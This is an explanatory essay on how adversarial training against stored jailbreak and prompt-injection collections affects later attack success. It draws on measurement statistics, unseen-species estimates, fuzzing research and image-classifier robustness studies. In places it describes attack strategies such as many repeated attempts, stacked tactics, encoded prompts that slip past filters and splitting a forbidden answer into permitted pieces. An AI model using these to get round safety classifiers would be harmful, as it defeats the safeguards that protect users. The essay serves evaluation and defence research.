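# Why collecting more attack examples may not reduce the rate of new successful attacks

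## What is collected, what is trained and what is counted

Developers of AI language models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Many developers also add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. People still find inputs that get past both. When developers learn of such an attack, they usually add it to a collection and train the model or the classifier to resist the whole collection. Whether a larger collection makes the next attack less likely to work is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as the rate of new attacks.

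### The attacks and where developers get them

A jailbreak is an input written by the user that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and turns the model away from the user's task. "Prompt injection" alone usually means this hidden kind, but *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls it "indirect" and classes jailbreaks as a type of "direct" prompt injection. Both attacks are related to an older one, the adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers first studied adversarial examples in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the classifier mislabel a picture.

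An attack collection is a set of past attacks that a developer uses for training or testing. The attacks can come from user logs, hired testers, public competitions and bounties, or automated search. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used several of these sources in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model. One set came from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several target models. Professional testers wrote another set, for agents that use a web browser. A third source was Shade, a Gray Swan program that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight to improve its own attacks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler automated search in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, prompting one model to write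 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances.

None of these sources gives a random sample of what attackers will try next. Logs contain what ordinary users attempt, and a developer can store only the successful attacks that somebody notices. Competitions collect attacks designed to win prizes. The Gray Swan selection favoured attacks that transferred well from one model to another, so an attack that worked on only one model was less likely to be included.

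### What training on a collection minimises

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs paired with the correct response. For image classifiers it has a precise objective, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

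In the formula, x is an image and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from a set S of allowed changes; in these experiments no pixel may change by more than 8/255 of its range. The network f has parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets further from y. The inner "max" gives the largest loss that any allowed change can cause for each image. 𝔼 averages these losses over images and labels drawn from the distribution D, and the outer "min" means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

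Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program searches for it. At each step it takes the network as it stands, nudges the image ten times in directions that raise the loss, and trains on the result. The attacks are therefore always fresh. (Even so, the best classifier in that study, a record in 2024, still mislabelled about a quarter of attacked images on a small standard benchmark.)

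Training on a fixed collection has a different objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(a_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here a₁ to aₘ are the m stored attacks, and each yᵢ is the correct response, such as a refusal or, for a prompt injection, continuing with the user's task. An average over attacks already found replaces the maximum, and this average can fall to zero while the worst case stays the same.

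Suppose 1,000 phrasings of a forbidden request work on the old model, and the collection contains 990 of them. After training, the new model resists all 990. An attacker who finds one of the remaining ten may still succeed, but training on the 990 could also have taught the model to resist those ten. This is also a form of transfer, of protection from one attack to another. The second formula neither requires it nor rules it out, and most of the experimental evidence on attack collections bears on how much of it occurs.

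Stored attacks also become outdated, because they worked on an older model and may not include the attacks that work best on the new one. A developer can move back towards the first formula by searching for attacks again after each round of training, as Google DeepMind does when it runs automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini.

Text has no neat equivalent of the 8/255 limit. Shi and colleagues call enumerating the space of all possible attacks "intractable", and they use "adversarial training" loosely, for any method that trains on adversarial data. In place of the set S, there is a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, know and spend. In a typical threat model for prompt injection, the attacker can plant text in an email but cannot edit the user's request.

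### Four quantities that pass for one

The easiest quantity to measure is how often old attacks succeed against the new model. This is a static test, meaning that its attacks were fixed before the defence was built. It is repeatable and takes few resources to run. The success rate tends to fall after training on a collection of attacks, because training minimised something close to it. Anthropic warned in the Opus 5 system card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

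The success rate per fresh attempt is harder to measure, because someone has to write or search for attacks against the finished defence (adaptive attacks). The rate is the share of those attempts that succeed. A related measure is the effort needed to get the first new success, in attempts, hours or money, which is probably closer to what an attacker cares about.

The number of new successes reported per month is the figure outsiders see most often, and it is the least informative about the model. It is roughly the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the chance that somebody reports a success. If the success rate falls from 5% to 1% while attempts rise from 1,000 to 5,000 a month, successes stay at 50 a month. A new bounty can raise the reported number even if the model doesn't change.

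The same fall from 5% to 1% looks very different depending on which of these quantities is used. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts to a first success is 1/p, and the probability of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| | Before training (5%) | After training (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts to first success | 20 | 100 |
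| Chance of success within 20 attempts | 64% | 18% |
| Chance of success within 500 attempts | over 99.99% | 99.3% |
| Successes from 1,000 attempts | 50 | 10 |

An attacker who gives up after 20 tries now usually fails, but one who uses a script to make 500 tries still gets in almost every time. With a 1% chance of success per try, the chance that at least one of 500 tries works is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. Training has cut the success rate per try to a fifth of what it was, but it has barely changed the success rate over 500 tries.

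### When attempts are not alike

The 99.3% figure assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is seldom true of real attacks. In an extreme case, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but 500 attempts at one randomly chosen request have only a 1% chance of producing any success, because repeating a request never changes its result.

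Reality lies somewhere in between. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success as varying from request to request according to a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that still resist after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), far more slowly than the 0.99^N that applies when every request has the same 1% chance. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average chance is again 1%, but under the paper's formula about 33% of requests succeed within 500 attempts. Halving the share that still resist would then take about a thousand times as many attempts, compared with 69 more attempts when all the chances are 1%.

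Published results also show success rising more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, Gray Swan's attacks on that model, from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts with a 4.7% chance each would have succeeded about 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred. The gap was larger for the newer Opus 5. When Anthropic used Shade to make 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. If every attempt had the same chance of success, about nine of the scenarios would have been broken, but all the successes were in one scenario.

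So a low average can mean that a model is slightly weak everywhere or badly weak in one place, and an attacker who can search for the weak place will do better than the average suggests. Jones and colleagues show why small tests miss such places. If request i has a chance pᵢ of producing the harmful output, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), and a few requests with a high pᵢ often account for most of it. A test that samples 100 requests from a pool of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing the worst one. Jones and colleagues instead extrapolated from the most dangerous requests in a sample of 900, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk at 90,000 requests. Their method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is no longer true when an attacker changes tactics after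 each new defence.

Attempts depend on each other in other ways too. An attacker who learns from failures becomes more likely to succeed, while one whose account is closed after 30 suspicious messages never reaches attempt 500. Anthropic makes the second point about its own tests, which let the attacker practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. The same prompt injection sent to a thousand inboxes is not a thousand independent attempts, because whatever makes it work on one agent will tend to make it work on the next.

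### How the measurement changes the number

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets successfully attacked, under a stated budget and judge. Changing the unit counted, the budget or the judge can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

The judge is usually another AI model that reads the response and decides whether the attack worked. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how the judge's errors affect the reported rate. If the true rate is p, and the judge recognises a share h of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, the expected reported rate is hp + f(1 − p). With a fairly good judge, where h is 97% and f is 5%, a fall in the true rate from 5% to 1% appears as a fall from 9.6% to 5.9%, so a fivefold reduction looks less than twofold.

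Automated judges can miss many successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the real successes but also raised some false alarms. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. If the true success rate were 5%, the rate measured with the weakest of these models would be 0.3% plus any false alarms.

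Judging errors also accumulate with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and the attacker collects 500 responses per request, 99.3% of requests will show at least one false success, even against a model that never failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that an attack based on mass repetition looked like the strongest of those compared until the researchers corrected for the judge's errors, after which it came last. The paper also finds, from 6,642 human labels, that common judges do little better than chance. However, the labellers saw only responses that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. The paper also swaps two percentages, giving 78% for its 1,437 harmful responses and 22% for its 5,205 harmless ones. The result is good evidence that an apparent success needs checking, but weaker evidence about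 how judges perform on ordinary traffic.

Some researchers now check whether apparent successes are real. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests and used three judge models to re-examine every apparent success. This removes false successes but cannot recover real ones that the first judge missed. Prompt injection is easier to score because a program can often check whether the agent sent the private data.

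The number of attempts allowed per request differs just as widely. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an older comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The higher score came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the lower came from a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The number of attempts can also change which method ranks higher. Feng and colleagues found that randomly altering letters in a request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but overtook it by the fifteenth and led by 93% to 75% after a thousand. Yet when VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that four large developers had disclosed by spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success grew with the number of attempts.

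The choice of target requests also affects the measured success rate. In one widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully, which a model may answer without breaking any rule, yet every such answer counts as a successful attack. The choice of attacks affects the rate too. In July 2026 Anthropic put the chance of breaking Opus 5 within 15 attempts at 2.0%. By September, its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gave 4.8% for the same model. Gray Swan's test had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and from 1,130 attacks to 1,804, and some requests now went to an older model when they triggered a safety classifier. Anthropic also stopped reporting results for models that competitors had targeted while the attacks were being gathered, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than its untargeted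 rivals.

Who attacks matters most and is the hardest factor to standardise. After some 6,000 public attempts on an AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) observed that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for attackers like those who took part.

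### Three possible answers

A larger collection might give real coverage. If it does, the success rate of new attacks should fall as the collection grows, even for attack families that the collection lacks. An attack family is a group of attacks that use the same tactic. Where one family ends depends on who sorts the attacks, so a claim of coverage is only as reliable as that sorting. The success rate would also have to fall without a matching rise in false blocks, which are harmless requests that a safeguard refuses, because a model can prevent all jailbreaks by refusing every request.

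Each doubling of the collection might instead make new attacks harder by a smaller amount than the one before. At some point, the money would do more good elsewhere.

With displacement, stored attacks stop working and attackers switch to others with little extra effort. A static test would show a large improvement, while the success rate of adaptive attacks, or the effort they take, barely changed. Displacement and diminishing returns can occur together in one system. A collection may cover the attack families it contains quite well, with each added example helping less, while attackers who can invent a new family are barely affected.

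## Theory: how many attacks a growing collection leaves unseen

A developer with 10,000 stored attacks would like to know what the collection is missing. Biologists have long had the same problem. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, then asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) reproduces Corbet's table, which shows that he caught 118 species exactly once, 74 exactly twice, 44 three times and so on. A method that Good and Toulmin published in 1956 alternately adds and subtracts these counts (118 − 74 + 44 − 24 and so on) and predicts 75 new species. The species Corbet rarely caught provide most of the information about those he had not yet seen.

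### The chance that the next attack is new

In *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, Eriksson (2026) separates three questions that people sometimes confuse: how many species exist, how many new ones a return trip of a given length will find, and how likely the next specimen is to be new. For attacks, the third question matters most. Its answer is the missing mass, the probability that the next attack drawn belongs to a family not yet seen.

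According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented a way to estimate such probabilities while they were breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. The Good-Turing estimate is

$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where n is the number of attacks collected and f₁ is the number of families seen exactly once. If 10,000 attacks include 800 families seen once, the missing mass is about 8%.

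This works because the next attack should have nearly the same chance of coming from a new family as the last one collected did. The last attack came from a new family only if none of the other 9,999 belong to that family, which is true of 800 attacks in the 10,000. Each attack was equally likely to arrive last, so the last one had about an 8% chance of being new.

The missing mass is not the attack success rate. An attack from a new family may fail anyway, and one from a known family may still work:

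$$\text{success rate} = (1-M)\,s_{\text{known}} + M\,s_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the missing mass M is 8%, and attacks succeed 1% of the time if their family is known and 40% if it is new. The overall success rate is then 4.1%. Collecting enough attacks to halve M would lower the rate to 2.6%. If training instead generalized well enough that only 10% of attacks from new families worked, the rate would fall to 1.7% with M still at 8%.

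The estimate also depends on how someone sorts the attacks into families. If every distinct wording counts as a family, nearly every attack is the only one in its family, and the estimated missing mass is close to 100%. If the same attacks are sorted into a dozen broad families with hundreds of members each, the estimate is zero. Both estimates are correct for the families chosen. The most useful sorting would put two attacks in one family whenever training on one protects against the other. A developer can learn which attacks belong together in this sense only by experiment, and the answer may change with the next model.

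Many collections are also poor samples for this purpose. A developer who removes duplicates, as the organisers of the Gray Swan competition did, loses part of the record of how often each family turned up. Examples may also arrive in clusters. Eriksson points out that butterflies of one species tend to gather, so days of trapping are more plausibly independent than individual butterflies are. Similarly, a tester who finds a trick that works may submit twenty variants of it in an afternoon. The family then looks common although only one person found it, and the estimate comes out too low.

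### When most families are rare

Suppose the 10,000 attacks fall into 1,600 families, half of which have a single member. How quickly the missing mass shrinks as the collection grows depends on how many rare families exist. If there were only these 1,600 families and all were equally common, 10,000 attacks would leave a missing mass of 0.2%, and 20,000 would leave about four in a million. But a sample of 10,000 from such a population would contain about 19 families seen once, and this collection contains 800. The real population must therefore have a long tail, meaning many families that each appear very rarely.

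A common model of a long tail makes the number of families found, K, grow as a power of the number of attacks:

$$K(n) = c\,n^{\gamma}, \qquad M(n) \approx \frac{dK}{dn} = \gamma\, c\, n^{\gamma-1}$$

The missing mass equals the expected number of new families per further attack, so it is the slope of the first curve. Eriksson estimates the exponent γ as the share of families seen only once, which here is 800/1,600 = 0.5. Corbet had already noticed that this share seemed to stay constant as his collection grew. When γ is 0.5, the number of families grows as n^0.5 and the missing mass falls as n^−0.5, so collecting 100 times as many attacks cuts the missing mass only tenfold.

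| Attacks collected | Families found | Missing mass | Blind attempts needed to hit a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 | about 5,060 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 100,000,000 | 160,000 | 0.08% | 1,250 |

The last column is 1/M, the average number of tries for an attacker who picks attacks at random from the same population. From the first row to the third, the developer collects a hundred times as many attacks, but the attacker needs only ten times as many tries on average. Halving the missing mass here requires collecting four times as many attacks, compared with 32 times as many if γ is 0.8 and about 2.4 times as many if γ is 0.2. Experiments on image classifiers show broadly similar diminishing returns.

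All of this assumes that the tail keeps its shape. Good and Toulmin's method does not need that assumption, but it is reliable only when the new sample is no larger than the old one. Orlitsky and colleagues found methods that work for larger new samples. They also proved that if a method has to work for every possible population, the new sample can be larger than the old one by at most a factor proportional to log n, where n is the size of the old sample. For 10,000 examples, the natural logarithm is about nine, so a forecast for a collection a hundred times larger rests mainly on the assumed shape of the tail.

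### Tactics in combination

Attackers can combine tactics, and the number of combinations soon exceeds what a developer could store. Fifty tactics taken three at a time give 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 combinations. Two hundred tactics give more than 1.3 million, not counting variations in wording or language.

A model that generalises does not need to see every combination. Suppose a collection has only 500 attacks, each combining three tactics chosen at random from the fifty. On average, each tactic appears 30 times. About 71% of all possible pairs appear at least once, but only 2.5% of the triples do. The 500 attacks cover nearly everything if the model learns to recognise each tactic whatever the other tactics are, but they leave more than 97% of the combinations uncovered if it learns only the particular triples in the collection. The model might also learn to judge what the requested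 answer would contain, which stays the same however the request is disguised, and then it would hardly need a list of tactics. We cannot tell from these counts which of these the model will learn. Resistance to each tactic alone also does not guarantee resistance to a combination, because one tactic may hide another.

Combined attacks also distort the Good-Turing estimate, because one attack can introduce several new tactics. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes the same problem in software testing, with an example in which the hundredth test of a program enters a new region and runs about a thousand new pieces of code. This brings the number of pieces seen only once in 100 tests to 1,021, so the formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such piece. There are three, which gives an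 estimate of 3%. On real programs, this method cut the median error to a fifth. A developer who gives each attack several labels could make the same correction.

### An attacker who chooses

Even with the correction, the Good-Turing estimate assumes that the next attack comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. This is a more serious problem than the one the correction addresses, because an attacker chooses attacks that still work.

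Suppose the developer trains on every known family and the new model resists them all. A missing mass of 8% implies that 92% of the next attacks will belong to familiar families. For a while that may be true, since people go on copying old prompts. But those attempts now fail, and people who want results stop making them. Every success comes from the unseen 8%, and the share of attempts from new families rises as attackers notice what works. The estimate was accurate for the traffic before training, and training changed the traffic. (Jailbreaks collected from real users do drift over time.)

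Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, states the limits of such an estimate for someone certifying a program. It applies only to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a search tool that is no more efficient, and only to flaws that the tester's tool could have triggered. In Böhme's example, an Android app fails when the battery is low. If the testing tool cannot simulate a low battery, a million clean tests give no information about that flaw. Similarly, a collection of typed English prompts gives no information about flaws that only pictures can trigger.

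### What software testers learned

Software testers have checked forecasts of this kind against later results, using samples of many millions. A fuzzer is a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treated each path that an input takes through the code as a species. After 12 hours on a library that reads image files, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had tried 124.8 million inputs and 95 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance was below one in a million. Doubling the data had cut the estimated missing mass about ninefold, far more than a long tail with γ = 0.5 would allow.

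The fuzzer in that experiment adapts a little, because it keeps inputs that reached new code and builds further inputs from them. Most of Böhme's forecasts of code coverage were still within one percentage point. In one of the failures, ten minutes into the run, the method predicted that the fuzzer would have covered 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but it had covered 83.3%, because its adaptive search had found a way into a new part of the program.

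Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) concluded in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimators substantially understate the residual risk for fuzzers that learn from feedback. An engineer who stops testing when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. Human attackers and language models that write attacks can change their approach much more freely than a fuzzer, so the estimators' error is probably at least as large for attack collections.

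Continuing to search with the same tool also takes much more computing power for each new flaw. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice the machines, a fuzzer found the same flaws in half the time, but finding each additional flaw within a fixed time could require doubling the number of machines. In their hypothetical example, a company goes from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds and fixes five more critical flaws. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would then find at most five more.

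When discoveries grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs n, the missing mass falls as 1/n, so a hundred times more data cuts it a hundredfold. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which code coverage also grew roughly logarithmically. If discoveries of attacks on language models followed the same pattern, large collections would help defenders far more than the table above suggests. But the result holds only for an attacker who uses the same search as the defender.

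A better search can reveal many more flaws in a program that looked well tested. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a scan of the Firefox browser with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in version 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found 271 more, which were fixed in version 150. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* counts 423 Firefox security fixes in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. The increase came from Mozilla's better search method, not from a sudden decline in Firefox's security.

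The public register of software flaws shows the same effect on a larger scale. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 a day later, against 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives monthly figures that rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and cites a full-year projection of 96,000, which both trackers had passed by mid-November. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, notes that more organisations may now register flaws, which would also raise the count.

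Attacks using these flaws rose too, though estimates of the rise vary with the counting method. Cornelißen estimates that attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of flaws, so when the total doubled, the number exploited roughly doubled too. Google's researchers, who use a much narrower count, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers exploit about 1% of the flaws that AI discovered. So the number of recorded flaws mostly reflects search effort and is a poor guide to how many attacks will happen. The same is true of the size of an attack collection, which a larger bounty can increase.

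In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all". That is plausible for a program, since a programmer can correct the faulty lines and leave the rest alone. But training a language model on one attack changes parameters that the model uses for everything else, so the training can fix other weaknesses or create new ones.

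### Proofs that some attack exists

Several theoretical results prove that a defended model must have some working attack left. Proving that an attack exists does not show how hard it is to find, so these results do not by themselves make collecting attacks futile. An encrypted file, for example, always has a key that opens it, but if the key is 128 bits long, someone testing a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

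Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved one. They prove that if the model has any chance at all of showing a behaviour, some prompt brings it out, with a probability that rises with the prompt's length. In simplified form, let w be the initial weight of the bad part, and let each well-chosen sentence of the prompt multiply the odds in its favour by e^b. After L sentences the odds are

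$$\frac{w}{1-w}\,e^{bL}$$

and the two parts are level when L is about ln(1/w)/b. If b is 0.1 and w is one in a thousand, that takes 69 sentences. Training that pushes w down to one in a million only raises the number to 138.

This ratio is discouraging for the developer, but it rests on several assumptions. The model has to weigh the text of a prompt as evidence in roughly this way, and the two parts have to stay distinguishable after training. The attacker also has to be able to submit a long prompt without a safety classifier stopping it. The prompt in the proof consists of text from the badly behaved part, which an attacker cannot sample directly, and the theorem does not limit how many attempts it could take to find a substitute. Training can make that search longer even if some working prompt always remains.

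An argument from cryptography is stronger on this point because it includes an efficient way to make the attack. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can easily disguise harmful prompts to some models so that no filter using much less computing power than the model can tell them from harmless ones. More examples would not help, since the filter lacks computing power rather than data.

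The argument is weakest in its assumptions about the system. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that every deployed model is one. The attack requires a model that can undo the disguise and will answer the hidden request, so a model trained to refuse that request can still refuse it. A developer can also block anything that looks encoded. This would block some harmless inputs too, but few ordinary users would notice. Ball and colleagues prove a related limit for filters on outputs and conclude that safety cannot come from outside filters alone. Their result leaves open how much developers can achieve by training the model itself.

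Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a knowledgeable attacker may be able to assemble a forbidden answer from several answers that a filter permits. No single message is then an attack, so collecting single prompts doesn't capture the attack. Only attackers who know how the pieces fit together can do this.

The geometric argument comes from image classifiers. In a space with very many dimensions, even a tiny region of errors lies close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues worked this out in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) for points spread evenly over spheres in 500 dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, at least half of all points lie within about z/√d of an error, where a standard normal variable exceeds z with probability equal to the error rate. For d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 0.10. Reducing the error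 rate ten-thousandfold, to one in a million, only about doubles the distance, to 0.21.

This conclusion also depends on its assumptions. It does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and on the spheres a classifier can achieve this simply by measuring each point's distance from the centre. Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and people recognise them without being fooled by invisible changes. The argument is even weaker for text, because words can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts and there is no agreed measure of the distance between two prompts. Even where the geometry applies, it gives the distance to the nearest error but not the number of attempts needed to find it, which depends on how much the attacker learns from each failed attempt about where to look next.

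## Experiments on image classifiers

Research on image classifiers is the longest record of developers training against known attacks and then facing new ones. It began in 2014, when Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adversarial training. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Results are usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly even when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit.

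### One large step or many small ones

Early adversarial training used a single-step attack that takes little compute. For every colour value in an image, the attack works out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, then moves all the values at once in those directions by the full amount allowed. This finds the most damaging change if the loss rises in a straight line over the allowed range. In a trained network the loss usually curves, so one large step can miss damaging changes that a search in small steps would find.

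Networks that had learned to resist the single-step attack often failed against multi-step attacks, which change the image slightly, recalculate the directions of change, and repeat. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general limit of single-step training, and adds that training on multi-step attacks takes more computation but protects better against other attacks.

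This happens because the training lowers the loss only at the exact points where the single jump lands. A network can reach an equally low training loss in two ways. It can give the right label throughout the allowed range, or its loss can bend sharply close to the image, so that the calculated direction leads somewhere harmless while damaging changes remain elsewhere in the range. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, after the gradient, the list of slopes that the attack follows.

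Fast training methods still have this weakness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the best fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With a guard against the collapse, all four runs avoided it and averaged 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about half a point above the strongest previously published fast method. A multi-step method that used several times as much compute still scored higher.

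Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the multi-step version in 2018. Their program computes a new attack on each training image, in several small steps, every time the image comes up. Stored attacks would soon become outdated because every update to the network changes where it is vulnerable.

A method called cascade adversarial training, also from 2018, comes closer to using an attack collection. Its developers trained one network, stored multi-step attacks computed on it, and trained a second network on those plus fresh single-step attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) compared the results with the limit on pixel changes set to about half its usual size. The second network kept 16% accuracy under a strong attack, while Madry and colleagues' method kept over 70%. The two methods differed in other ways too, so we can't attribute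 the whole gap to stored attacks, but it is in the direction we would expect if stored attacks become less useful for training as the network changes.

### Re-examining published defences

Athalye and colleagues made that comparison as part of a wider check of nine papers from a leading 2018 conference. All nine reported robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, and the check excluded defences with a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set. Madry and colleagues' method and cascade training held up, though cascade training's developers had reported only modest protection.

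Most developers whose defences were broken had tested them, but with attacks suited to ordinary networks. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. The strongest attack its developers tried left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised their attack for the average over those choices and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence switched off parts of the network at random, and its developers had tried only a single-step attack.

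In both cases the old attack failed because it could no longer find the network's errors, which were still there. A static test gives the same good score whether a defence has removed a network's errors or only hidden them from one kind of search.

An attacker who computes image changes on the defended network itself should do at least as well as one who reuses images altered to fool a different network. Yet one defended network in the study kept 80% accuracy against the direct attack and only 67% against reused images, which suggested that the direct attack was getting stuck. Its developers had combined a new way of encoding pixels with adversarial training, but the training used an attack that Athalye and colleagues considered comparatively weak. A better attack cut the network's accuracy to 30%, while Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, without the new encoding, kept about 50%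 under the same limit on image changes. So the network had trained on attacks at every step but had learned to resist mainly weak ones.

By 2020 nearly every new defence included some test against adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each to illustrate a different idea, and reported on all of them whatever the outcome. They defeated all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended baseline network.

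Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Many of the original papers had tested their defence with an attack that had beaten a different one, without adapting it. Such an attack was adaptive against the defence it was written for, but it is close to a static test of a new one. Tramèr and colleagues instead studied each defence's code, guessed its weak point and revised the attack when it failed. No single strategy worked on all thirteen. They sent their results to the developers, all but one of whom replied and agreed that the attacks worked.

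The researchers picked the thirteen defences for variety and not at random, so the failure of all thirteen does not show how often published defences fail. It is better evidence about the tests, since in every case a competent evaluation had reported far more protection than the defence gave. The study also qualifies the good record of adversarial training. Several of the thirteen papers combined adversarial training with a new idea, and many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training does not protect against an attack that finds the network's errors if the attack used in training seldom finds them.

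Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate this kind of work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested that conclusion by giving language-model agents the code of real published defences. One agent broke 13% of them, and another with a stronger model broke 21%. Current agents would probably score much higher. If agents can now do most of this work, developers could run a proper adaptive attack on every defence before publishing it.

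### What scale has bought

Training on fresh multi-step attacks had held up under re-examination, so researchers worked on improving it. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel may change by at most 8/255 of its range.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44% | Madry and colleagues' fresh multi-step attacks |
| 2023 | 71% | Tens of millions of synthetic images, a revised network design |
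| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic images, a better balance of network and data size |
| 2024 | 75.28% | A filter on the network's internal signals, added after training |

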